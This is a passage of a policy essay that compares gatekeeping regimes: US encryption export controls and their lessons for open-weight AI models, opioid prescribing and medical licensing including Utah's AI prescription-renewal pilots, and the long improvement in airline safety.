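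Three GCHQ staff had worked out the main techniques of public-key cryptography by 1974, as Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre. GCHQ did not admit this until 1997. The Stanford researchers developed the idea without access to classified work, so secrecy gave the agencies a lead of about three years. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, wrote in 1979 that the "surest hardship" ahead was the world's growing education in cryptography.

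### Pressure on researchers

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society publishing Hellman's papers, warning that publication might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address. Stanford's lawyer thought the researchers could legally go ahead, but told Hellman that if a court convicted him, the university could not go to jail for him. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers for them, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that a Senate committee attributed the letter to Meyer's personal initiative.

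The Patent Office was also imposing secrecy. It ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, and threatened him with two years in prison if he did. It put a similar order on three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them in 1978.

Inman then tried for a law like the one that restricts atomic secrets, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer controls on trade and research. He settled for asking researchers to send their papers to the NSA voluntarily before publication. By 1982 the agency had seen about 46 papers, objected to two, and resolved both cases with the authors. Voluntary review was manageable while the field had, by Wallerstein's count, a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The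 NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published without review as the field grew, although the biggest ones had already appeared in 1976 and 1977. Inman recalled that the system broke down after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

### Weaker products for everyone

The NSA had much more success with products than with papers. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the government approved for banks and other civilian users. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had weakened the standard, but declassified documents have since made his denial look misleading at best.

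Export law was the stronger tool. The government classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence for each customer, which could take weeks or months. For computers, officials had to consider whether a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The munitions law had no such test. (CoCom restricted encryption too.)

These rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where Congress had never restricted its use, because companies mostly sold Americans the exportable version too. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, especially when a stronger domestic version would show foreign customers that they weren't getting the best.

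In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so small changes in length make a large difference. The dates in the table come from Diffie and Landau and from the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| Date | Longest key with easy export approval | Work to break, compared with 40 bits |
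|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | 1 |
| Late 1996 | 56 bits, if the maker promised to build in a way to recover keys | 65,536 times |
| September 1998 | 56 bits, without the promise | 65,536 times |
| January 2000 | Any length, for most buyers | about 3 × 10²⁶ times for a 128-bit key |

A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 5,500 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government allowed 56-bit products to be exported freely, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

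### Clipper, Zimmermann and Bernstein

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls with a strong 80-bit key, but two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Use was voluntary, and few adopted it. The chip had little to offer foreign buyers, since the American government would be able to decrypt their calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could disable the government's access while keeping the strong encryption.

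Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, had meanwhile written a free program for encrypting email, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for years and dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop it. Officials maintained that people could freely export the code on paper but needed a licence to send the same text electronically.

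Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that position in court, arguing that the licence requirement violated his right to free speech. He won in the district court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with him. It then withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first and the rehearing never took place. Other courts had ruled for the government in similar cases, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

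### Why the government gave way

In 1996 the National Research Council published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Congress had asked for the study, and thirteen of the sixteen experts on the panel that wrote it had security clearances. The panel concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" and recommended looser export rules. Opponents of the controls had expected the panel to back the government, because many of its members had worked there.

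That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. In his memorandum, Clinton (1996) cited the economic interests at stake in the encryption market and argued that Commerce could control exports without compromising foreign policy or national security. The change was smaller than it looked, because staff moved from State to Commerce with the work and the Justice Department gained a vote on policy.

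The government made a larger retreat in January 2000, when key length largely stopped mattering and most products needed only one technical review. It kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for protecting national communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. The European Union freed trade in encryption products among its members and close partners that June, and the United States matched it within weeks.

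Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. Internet commerce needed encryption, and volunteers around the world were writing free software that had no single manufacturer to regulate. The Pentagon wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure only if companies could also sell the secure version abroad. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change, needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

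### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

To comply with the old rules, software makers had built weak "export-grade" ciphers into the standard that protects web traffic, and the ciphers stayed there after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited them. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted still accepted the weak ciphers, as did 9.6% of the million most popular sites. Matthew Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, put the number of trusted sites at 14 million, so about five million were exposed. The exposed sites included those of the NSA and the White House, and the FBI's page for public tips.

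In May a second team reported a related weakness in 8.4% of the top million sites (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2015). These scans counted sites that attackers could have exploited, but they don't show how many of those sites attackers did exploit.

The repair was quick once people knew about the problem. The share of trusted servers that accepted the ciphers in the March scan fell to 6.5% within a week and to 1.8% a year later, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). So hardly anyone still needed the ciphers. They had survived for 15 years, three quarters of a work generation, because nobody had a strong reason to remove them. Police and emergency radios may have had a similar problem. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) links export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers found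 in a widely used radio standard in 2023.

### Defeat or justified relaxation

One reading is that the regime failed because knowledge of cryptography spread. Those it had to control were once a few governments and their suppliers, but they came to include every competent programmer, and no licensing office can supervise all of them. Regulators noticed the spread too. In its report for 2000, the Commerce Department described the number of countries able to produce highly sophisticated encryption as small and concluded that export controls could be very effective. A year later it described the number as growing and reached the same conclusion.

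But the dates don't fit this reading well. The essential knowledge was public by 1977, yet the controls kept strong encryption out of most products for another 20 years. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The regime still had a choke point in the handful of American companies whose software most of the world used. Free software and foreign competitors made those companies less of a choke point in the 1990s, just as online commerce gave millions of people a reason to want encryption.

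The other reading is that the relaxation was justified, because the controls had become more burdensome than the danger warranted. The agencies mainly feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA couldn't break. Inman later said that this happened more slowly and did less damage than expected, and Bomgardner writes that the NSA "continued to successfully prosecute its mission". Both are obviously loyal to the agency, and the real losses are secret. Still, the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an agency collecting enormous amounts of information, partly by getting round encryption or weakening it.

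More of the fear about criminals came true. Drug dealers use encrypted messaging, and police often can't open a suspect's phone. Ransomware gangs use public-key cryptography to lock their victims' files, a harm that hardly came up in the debates of the 1990s. Police have found other ways in. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into the encrypted phone network EncroChat, which led to thousands of arrests. Terrorism turned out to be a weaker argument for the controls than their defenders expected. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks of September 2001, and a senator who called for new controls afterwards gave up within weeks.

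Hellman had warned in 1977 that weak commercial encryption would become a threat to national security, and Inman eventually agreed. He told Stanford Magazine that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach companies. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, American cybersecurity officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging.

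Both readings are partly right. The spread of cryptography explains why the controls could not have lasted much beyond 2000, and the record since then suggests that ending them was right. The government had good evidence for relaxing them by 1996 but moved decisively only when Congress was about to act and an election was approaching. Internal decay played little part, since the NSA remained highly skilled throughout.

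### Algorithms and AI models

Like PGP, an open-weight AI model is a file that nobody can recall once it is published. Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, calls the encryption controls a cautionary tale and warns governments against relying on controlling how software or model weights are distributed. American courts might also treat publishing weights as protected speech, a question that Bernstein's case left open even for ordinary code.

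The biggest difference is in the resources needed to start from scratch. Two small groups invented public-key cryptography within a few years of each other, with little more than mathematics, whereas a laboratory that wants to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands of advanced chips. That gives governments a physical choke point that the NSA never had. But controlling chips only makes it harder to create a model. Once a developer has released one, other people can run or modify it with far less hardware. A later section looks at how soon open-weight models catch up with controlled ones. Training methods also keep improving, so matching a given model takes less computing power each year. Vermeer cautions that control over hardware may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose machines.

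The good outcome for encryption may not carry over to AI either. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, so its spread made banks, companies and even governments safer. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as much as defenders, and a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would give the victims no matching protection.

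## Doctors and the prescription of dangerous drugs

Pharmacology is public knowledge, as cryptography became in the 1970s. Anyone can look up how much morphine relieves pain and how much kills, so governments control who may prescribe it. They have given that power mainly to doctors, about a million of whom hold active licences in the United States. This competent minority is far larger than the fifty or so good bomb designers of the late 1980s. No government office could watch so many doctors at work, so the profession largely governs itself. Older doctors teach the younger ones, write their examinations and sit on the boards that punish misconduct.

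A medical graduate must pass a three-part national examination and train under supervision to get a state licence. The licence lets the doctor prescribe strong drugs, which have *prescription-only status*, meaning that a pharmacist may not sell them without a licensed prescriber's order. To prescribe *controlled drugs*, the ones people tend to misuse, the doctor must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a federal police agency. The law sorts these drugs into schedules. Heroin is in Schedule I, which doctors can't prescribe, while morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl are in Schedule II, the strictest class they can prescribe. If a doctor misbehaves, the state's disciplinary board can suspend or revoke the licence.

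Doctors pass an examination and get a licence at the start of a career that may last 35 years. After that, a board usually looks closely at a doctor only if somebody complains. If about 3% of doctors retire each year, a little over half of the profession is replaced in a work generation, so a change in what medical schools teach takes decades to reach most patients.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

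Economists have often suspected that licensing benefits licence holders more than the people they serve. Licence holders earn 11% to 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Licensing can keep incompetent people out, but it can also raise prices and push poorer customers towards worse alternatives. Modern medicine is a poor setting for measuring which effect is larger, because a hospital patient sees many licensed people and nobody can tell whose licence made a difference.

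*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides clearer evidence from the early twentieth century, when most American women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require licences for midwives. The study compared the change in maternal deaths in those states with the change over the same years in states without such a law, adjusting for factors such as the number of doctors and the quality of milk and water. It found that licensing cut maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or about 50 per 100,000 births at the average rate of the time. Midwives attended roughly 40% of births before the First World War, so if the whole effect came through them, deaths among their own patients fell by about 18%.

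Generally better hygiene might have produced the same pattern, so the team also looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth. The midwife laws made no difference to those deaths. Data from individual cities gave a similar estimate of 6.7%.

This is good evidence that licensing can protect people, but it comes from a market that previously had no rules. Adding requirements to an existing licence seems to do much less. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of Air Force recruits, which found that those from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth, although basic dental work cost more there. Most of the benefit may come from having some standard, even a modest one. Mississippi, for example, judged its midwives on character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an examination.

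The doctors who campaigned for these laws were also partly wrong about the danger. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, the infection behind nearly half of maternal deaths, and many wanted to abolish midwifery. Studies at the time found that mothers attended by a doctor died more often than those attended by a trained midwife, probably because doctors used forceps too freely and carried infections from their other patients.

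### Opioids: a relaxation on thin evidence

Around 1990, American doctors had good reason to think they were too cautious with opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. Many cancer patients were dying in pain that these drugs would have relieved. Some pain specialists also argued that opioids were safe for treating back pain or arthritis over many years. Their best-known evidence was a 1980 letter to a medical journal, about 100 words long, that reported four cases of addiction among nearly 12,000 hospital patients. Those patients had taken the drugs under supervision, and the letter did not cover people who took them at home for years.

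This relaxation was probably justified for dying patients, and from outside it looked justified in general, but nobody had run a long trial of opioids in people with chronic pain. In 2018, about one work generation after the prescribing boom began, researchers published a year-long trial comparing opioids with ordinary painkillers for back, hip and knee pain. They found that opioids worked no better.

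Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a 12-hour form of oxycodone, in January 1996. Users soon discovered that crushing the pill released the whole dose at once. Opioid prescribing rose until 2012, when pharmacies dispensed more than 255 million prescriptions, according to the archived *U.S. Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps*. The last two rates in the table are from CDC's *Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* (2024), which the agency updated in August 2026. The deaths include those from illegal opioids.

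| Year | Opioid prescriptions per 100 people | Opioid overdose deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 72.4 | about 17,500 |
| 2012 | 81.3 | about 23,000 |
| 2019 | 46.8 | about 50,000 |
| 2024 | 35.4 | about 54,000 |

Prescribing fell by 56% in twelve years while deaths more than doubled (they peaked at about 82,000 in 2022). Doctors also wrote weaker or shorter prescriptions. The American Medical Association reports that the number of prescriptions fell by about half from 2012 to 2024 while the total dose fell by 65%, so the average prescription contained roughly 27% less of the drug. The decline in prescribing may be nearly over, since prescriptions rose in 22 states between 2023 and 2024.

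### Three copies of every prescription

California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had a stricter rule when OxyContin arrived in 1996. In these *triplicate* states, doctors had to prescribe Schedule II drugs on a special form from the state. The doctor kept one copy and gave the patient two for the pharmacist, who sent one to the state's drug monitors. California had introduced the system in 1939.

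The triplicate forms were a nuisance and reminded doctors that someone might read their prescriptions. In 2001 over 40% of California's doctors had not requested any forms, so they could not prescribe Schedule II opioids. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) uses Purdue's launch plans and market research, obtained from court cases. The company's focus groups had found doctors in triplicate states unenthusiastic about OxyContin, and the researchers it hired advised promoting the drug only in other states.

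The five states therefore make a natural experiment. Before 1996 they had more overdose deaths than the rest of the country, and the rates in both groups moved in parallel. After the launch they received less than half as much OxyContin per person as the other states, and their overdose deaths grew much more slowly. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer drug overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017, and 45% fewer opioid deaths, if they had also been triplicate states in 1996.

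All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, yet the gap continued to grow. These states did better because the rule was still in force when Purdue decided where to send its salespeople, and the company's early choices had effects for decades. In 2024 California and New York were still among the four states with the lowest rates of opioid prescribing. Years under a strict rule had apparently not made doctors cautious enough to resist a sales campaign once the rule was gone. Indiana and Michigan had also used triplicate forms, but gave them up two years before OxyContin appeared, and their deaths then rose much as they did in states that had never had the rule.

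The gap could be a coincidence, since one group had only two states and the other had five. But the economists tested other explanations, such as local economies and city size, and found that none accounted for it. The study also measured only the benefit of the forms. The forms must have deterred some doctors from treating severe pain, and nobody has counted those patients.

### What doctors learned, and when

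Training might change a doctor's habits even if the rules barely did. Schnell and Currie (2018), in *Addressing the Opioid Epidemic*, matched the opioid prescriptions that 742,297 doctors wrote from 2006 to 2014 to the medical schools they attended. General practitioners who had trained at Harvard, the top-ranked school, wrote an average of 180 opioid prescriptions a year. Those from the lowest-ranked schools wrote nearly 550, though they had passed the same kind of examination and held the same kind of licence.

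Much of that gap has nothing to do with teaching, since graduates of different schools work in different places and see different patients. Among general practitioners in the same county, it shrank to about 70 prescriptions a year. Three further findings suggest that training explains part of what is left:

- The pattern persisted, though more weakly, among doctors working at the same address.
- It almost vanished in anaesthesiology, pain medicine and rehabilitation, where doctors study opioids in detail after medical school.
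- It was weaker among recent graduates. From their estimates, the gap between the top school and the school ranked 60th works out at about 110 prescriptions a year for general practitioners who graduated before 1976, but only about 43 for those who graduated from 1996 to 2005. Top schools had become harder to get into, so a difference in the students themselves should have made the gap wider.

The data do not show how many patients each doctor saw, but the pattern also held for Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, where that number is available. A bigger doubt about the last finding is that the recent graduates were also younger, and doctors may prescribe differently as they age. If that finding holds up, replacing old doctors with new ones made this competent minority more careful, because good practice spread from the best schools to the others. Turnover can therefore strengthen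 or weaken a profession, depending on what the teachers believe. The same schools had taught the optimistic view of opioids, and as late as 2016 a review of all four medical schools in Massachusetts found no standard to ensure that every student learned to prescribe them safely.

### How the sellers reached the gatekeepers

A doctor who prescribes opioids is supposed to guard against misuse by patients and overselling by manufacturers. But doctors depend on both groups. A patient in pain asks for help in person, and refusing a prescription takes longer than writing one. Manufacturers provide much of what a busy doctor hears about a new drug.

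Alpert and colleagues describe how Purdue's sales representatives for OxyContin concentrated on family doctors, who had rarely used strong opioids for long-term pain and knew less about them than specialists did. The representatives told doctors that slow release made the drug harder to abuse. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal body that approves medicines, had allowed the label to say that this was believed to be true. The FDA officer who led the review took a job at Purdue a few years later. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, told hospitals in 2001 to assess every patient's pain, and Purdue helped pay for its teaching materials on the subject. Annual sales of OxyContin rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000 and $3.1 billion in 2010.

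Opioid makers did not need to bribe doctors to influence them. Scott Hadland and colleagues reported in 2018 that doctors who had accepted anything from opioid makers in 2014, usually meals, wrote 9% more opioid prescriptions the next year than doctors who had not. The meals may not have caused all of the difference, because companies may have courted doctors who already liked their products. But meals are cheap, so even a small effect would be profitable for a company that sells a billion dollars' worth of pills.

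Discipline by colleagues did little to correct this. When Catherine DesRoches and colleagues surveyed almost 1,900 American doctors in 2009, 17% knew personally of a colleague who was impaired or incompetent. A third of those had not reported the most recent case, most often because they thought somebody else was dealing with it. Four crews at Minot missed six nuclear warheads for roughly the same reason. In 2010, 98 of the 100 doctors who sold the most oxycodone directly from their offices were in Florida, where lax rules had allowed "pill mills" to serve customers from all over the eastern United States. These doctors were easy to find, but the state's boards had not stopped them.

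The government could also limit supply through the DEA, which sets a yearly quota for how much of each Schedule II drug American manufacturers may make. But the quota was meant to meet medical need, and the DEA took prescriptions as evidence of need, so the limit depended on doctors' own restraint. The DEA raised the oxycodone quota by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, during the worst of the prescribing boom.

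The doctors of 2005 had passed harder examinations than their teachers and knew more medicine, but they had lost their independence and some of the wariness of an earlier generation, which had seen more addiction. If this was internal decay, a test of skill would not have detected it.

### The move to heroin and fentanyl

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush. People abused OxyContin less, but many of them were already dependent, and heroin dealers could sell them a substitute. Heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to more than 10,000 in 2014.

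The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula found in 2018 that heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most, and calculated that the reformulated pill could explain up to 80% of the national increase. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found in 2019 that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the reformulation. They estimated that each prescription-opioid death it prevented was replaced by a heroin death. From about 2013, dealers increasingly sold illegally made fentanyl, alone or mixed with heroin, which is weaker and has to be made from poppies. By 2022 fentanyl accounted for about nine in ten opioid deaths.

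Closing a source sometimes has a better result. Florida shut its pill mills in 2010 and 2011, and by 2012 its rate of deaths involving oxycodone had halved. Heroin deaths more than doubled, but from a much lower level, and total overdose deaths fell by about a sixth. Fentanyl later reached Florida, and the deaths it caused cancelled out that fall. If the pill mills had stayed open, more people might have started on opioids and later died of fentanyl, so the long-run benefit of closing them may be larger than the death rate suggests.

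Tighter prescribing also hurt patients who had taken their opioids as prescribed. A 2021 study of more than 113,000 Americans on stable high doses found 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year after doctors began cutting the dose, compared with 5.5 when they left it unchanged. Doctors may have been more likely to cut doses for sicker or higher-risk patients, but the FDA had already warned in 2019 against reducing doses suddenly, and the CDC softened its guidance in 2022.

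The same rule can therefore have opposite effects at different times. In 1996, triplicate prescription forms kept people from becoming dependent. Restrictions after 2010 affected several million people who were already dependent, and by then doctors no longer controlled the only supply.

### Antibiotics

Antibiotics are a useful check on how much of this was due to Purdue. Doctors overprescribe them too, although no antibiotic has had a sales campaign like OxyContin's and hardly anybody craves them. Katherine Fleming-Dutra and colleagues estimated in 2016, from a large survey of visits to American clinics and emergency departments, that at least 30% of antibiotic prescriptions from those visits were unnecessary. For coughs, colds and other respiratory complaints, the share was about half. The patient hopes for a pill, the doctor can't be sure that the infection is viral, and the resistant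 bacteria that overprescribing encourages mostly harm strangers.

*Stewardship* programmes, in which hospitals or clinics review and guide the use of antibiotics, have reduced unnecessary use. A 2017 Cochrane review of 221 hospital studies found that they shortened treatment from eleven days to about nine without increasing deaths. In clinics, Daniella Meeker and colleagues ran a trial with 248 American clinicians. One group received a monthly email saying whether they were among the best tenth of their colleagues. Their rate of unnecessary prescriptions for breathing infections fell from 20% to 4% in 18 months. The rate also fell among clinicians who received no intervention, from 24% to 13%, perhaps because they knew that researchers were watching. The emails therefore account for only about five percentage points of the improvement.

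A year after the emails stopped, the rate had risen from 5% to 6%. In another group, where the computer had required doctors to write a justification that stayed in the patient's record, the rate rose from 6% to 10% after the prompt ended. Both relapses were partial, but they happened within a year and with nearly the same staff. Unlike an examination that a doctor passes once, a review is a safeguard that somebody has to keep running.

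### Nurses, pharmacists and software

Having fewer gatekeepers is the simplest response to careless ones, but it causes harm when it keeps qualified people from prescribing. The opioid epidemic provides the clearest example. Buprenorphine is a much less lethal opioid that treats addiction. From 2000 until the end of 2022, American doctors needed special permission to prescribe it for addiction, but only an ordinary DEA registration to prescribe oxycodone. France let all its general practitioners prescribe buprenorphine from 1995, and its heroin overdose deaths fell by about four fifths in four years. Other changes, such as easier access to clean needles and methadone, probably contributed.

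Evidence from other professions also favours wider access, or at least does not show much danger from it. Anderson and colleagues cite research finding that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs did not reduce infant mortality but made children's check-ups more expensive. Requiring doctors to supervise nurse-midwives did not improve birth outcomes either, and was associated with more caesareans. The economist Jessica Kiser found that home births increased by 20% to 30% when states licensed midwives who were not nurses, with little sign of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. Those who chose home births were mostly at low risk, so her findings are weak evidence about difficult pregnancies.

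In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved American programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's system covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes first prescriptions and controlled drugs. A chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their health, looks up the old prescription in a pharmacy database, and then renews it or passes the patient to a doctor.

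There is a serious case for AI-driven prescription renewals. Delay is dangerous too, since people who run out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may have a stroke, and none of the drugs involved has a black market like oxycodone's. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI gives the example of a patient whose latest blood tests should have led a doctor to change or stop the drug.

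Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two reviewing doctors found 97% of those renewals appropriate. That leaves about two doubtful renewals in every 100 requests. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. These figures would be more useful alongside the error rate of doctors who renew prescriptions in the usual way, often in a few seconds between appointments. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, much as aircraft makers' employees do some of the checking for aviation regulators. The state has since begun an independent review.

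Utah's medical licensing board had no part in the decision. Its head told the Associated Press that members learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the programme. Eleven board members asked the state to stop it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) objected that they had acted outside the board's public meetings but promised to involve the board more, and the two sides now have a joint working group. The board's members have professional interests to protect, like the doctors who once campaigned against midwives, but they also have the most experience in Utah of prescriptions that go wrong.

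Tanner reports that in early November a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every Doctronic renewal, although the company had said in July that it expected full automation soon. In April the state also agreed to let a second company's AI renew some psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a third programme, from October, in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne from a list of eight creams and other skin treatments. Doctors check the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy and the next 400 afterwards. After that, a doctor has to review only a tenth, once a month.

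An AI prescriber would remove the differences that Schnell and Currie found between doctors from different schools, because every patient would deal with the same system. But its mistakes would also be the same everywhere, as would any bias that a seller introduced. Purdue had to send representatives to thousands of individual doctors. In 2016 it found a quicker way to influence them, and paid nearly $1 million to Practice Fusion, whose software kept patient records for tens of thousands of American doctors, to add an alert. The alert prompted doctors to consider the kind of long-acting opioid that Purdue sold, and it appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in 2019.

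## Airline safety: a system that improved as it grew

Airlines are the strongest counterexample to the idea that competent minorities weaken as the system around them grows. Far more people fly than did 50 years ago, and a passenger is far less likely to die on a flight. The minority here is the pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers who run the flights and the engineers who design the aircraft. The gatekeepers are national regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, which decide who may fly, build or repair an airliner.

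Arnold Barnett of MIT has spent decades measuring the chance that a passenger who boards an airliner will die in an accident or an attack. The risks in the table come from his latest study, as given in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The passenger numbers come from IndexMundi's *World*, except those for 2021 and 2022, which are rough international estimates. The last column multiplies the risk by the number of passengers.

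| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Passengers per year | Implied deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 0.4 billion | about 1,200 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 0.7 billion | about 950 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.2 billion | about 900 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1.8 billion | about 660 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 3.0 billion | about 380 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 3.2 billion | about 230 |

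In Weinberg's terms, *p* fell 39-fold while *N* rose about eightfold, so total deaths fell too. The aviation data firm Cirium found a similar decline in its count of passenger deaths, from about 1,000 a year before 2000 to 304 a year in the 2010s and 137 a year from 2020 to 2024. Flights quadrupled between 1970 and 2019, and regulators had to license the extra crews and aircraft, so the guarded population also grew.

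Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers in 2025, and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) counted 387 deaths. If flying had been as dangerous as it was in 1968–77, about 14,000 passengers would have died.

The improvement may have slowed recently. The 2025 figure works out at one death per 13 million passengers, no better than in 2018–22, and Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* describes the latest ten-year figures as fairly constant around their best-ever level. But crashes are now so rare that it is hard to tell. According to ICAO (2025), deaths rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that a single Air India crash killed 260 of the people who died in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025. If the true average were seven a year, chance would produce four or fewer in about one year in six,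 and ten or more about as often.

### Why flying got safer

Some of the improvement came from better machines. Barnett's study measures results rather than causes, but he suggests that collision-avoidance systems helped, along with training and the work of regulators and investigators.

Aircraft can't be the whole explanation, because airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers but their safety records differ widely. Barnett sorts countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–22, the risk was about 1 in 80 million in the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China and India. In the third group, it was about 1 in 2.2 million, 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. That is close to the world average for 1998–2007, so the third group was roughly one work generation behind. Some of the gap must come from older aircraft, worse airports and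 difficult terrain. But ICAO's audits also find that many national regulators lack qualified staff and fail to resolve safety problems they have already identified. Countries can also move between groups. Barnett's *Aviation Safety* (2020) singles out China for exceptional progress.

**Licensing and recurrent testing.** Unlike doctors, who qualify once, American airline captains must return to a simulator every six months for a test or further training, and can lose the right to fly if they fail. There is decent evidence that pilots need the practice. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. They could still handle the controls, but many lost track of where they were or failed to recognise faulty instruments. The study shows that skills fade, but it did not measure how many crashes the tests prevent.

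Requiring more experience seems to matter less. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, the United States raised the minimum for airline co-pilots from about 250 flight hours to 1,500 in most cases. Both pilots in that crash had more than 1,500. European co-pilots can start with a few hundred, and Barnett puts Europe in the same low-risk group as the United States.

**Independent investigation.** In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA, which does. It can only recommend changes. The best evidence that investigations work is that some kinds of crash have become rare after investigators explained them. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early on the way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required large airliners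 to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and crashes of that kind became much rarer among American airlines. It is harder to show that the board's independence mattered, since a good investigator inside the FAA might have recommended the same alarm. The airlines' trade association also worries that late accident reports are holding back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

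Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the FAA therefore began paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system open to everyone in aviation. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could take away their licences. A pilot who makes an honest mistake can report it within ten days. NASA removes the pilot's name, and the FAA waives any penalty unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

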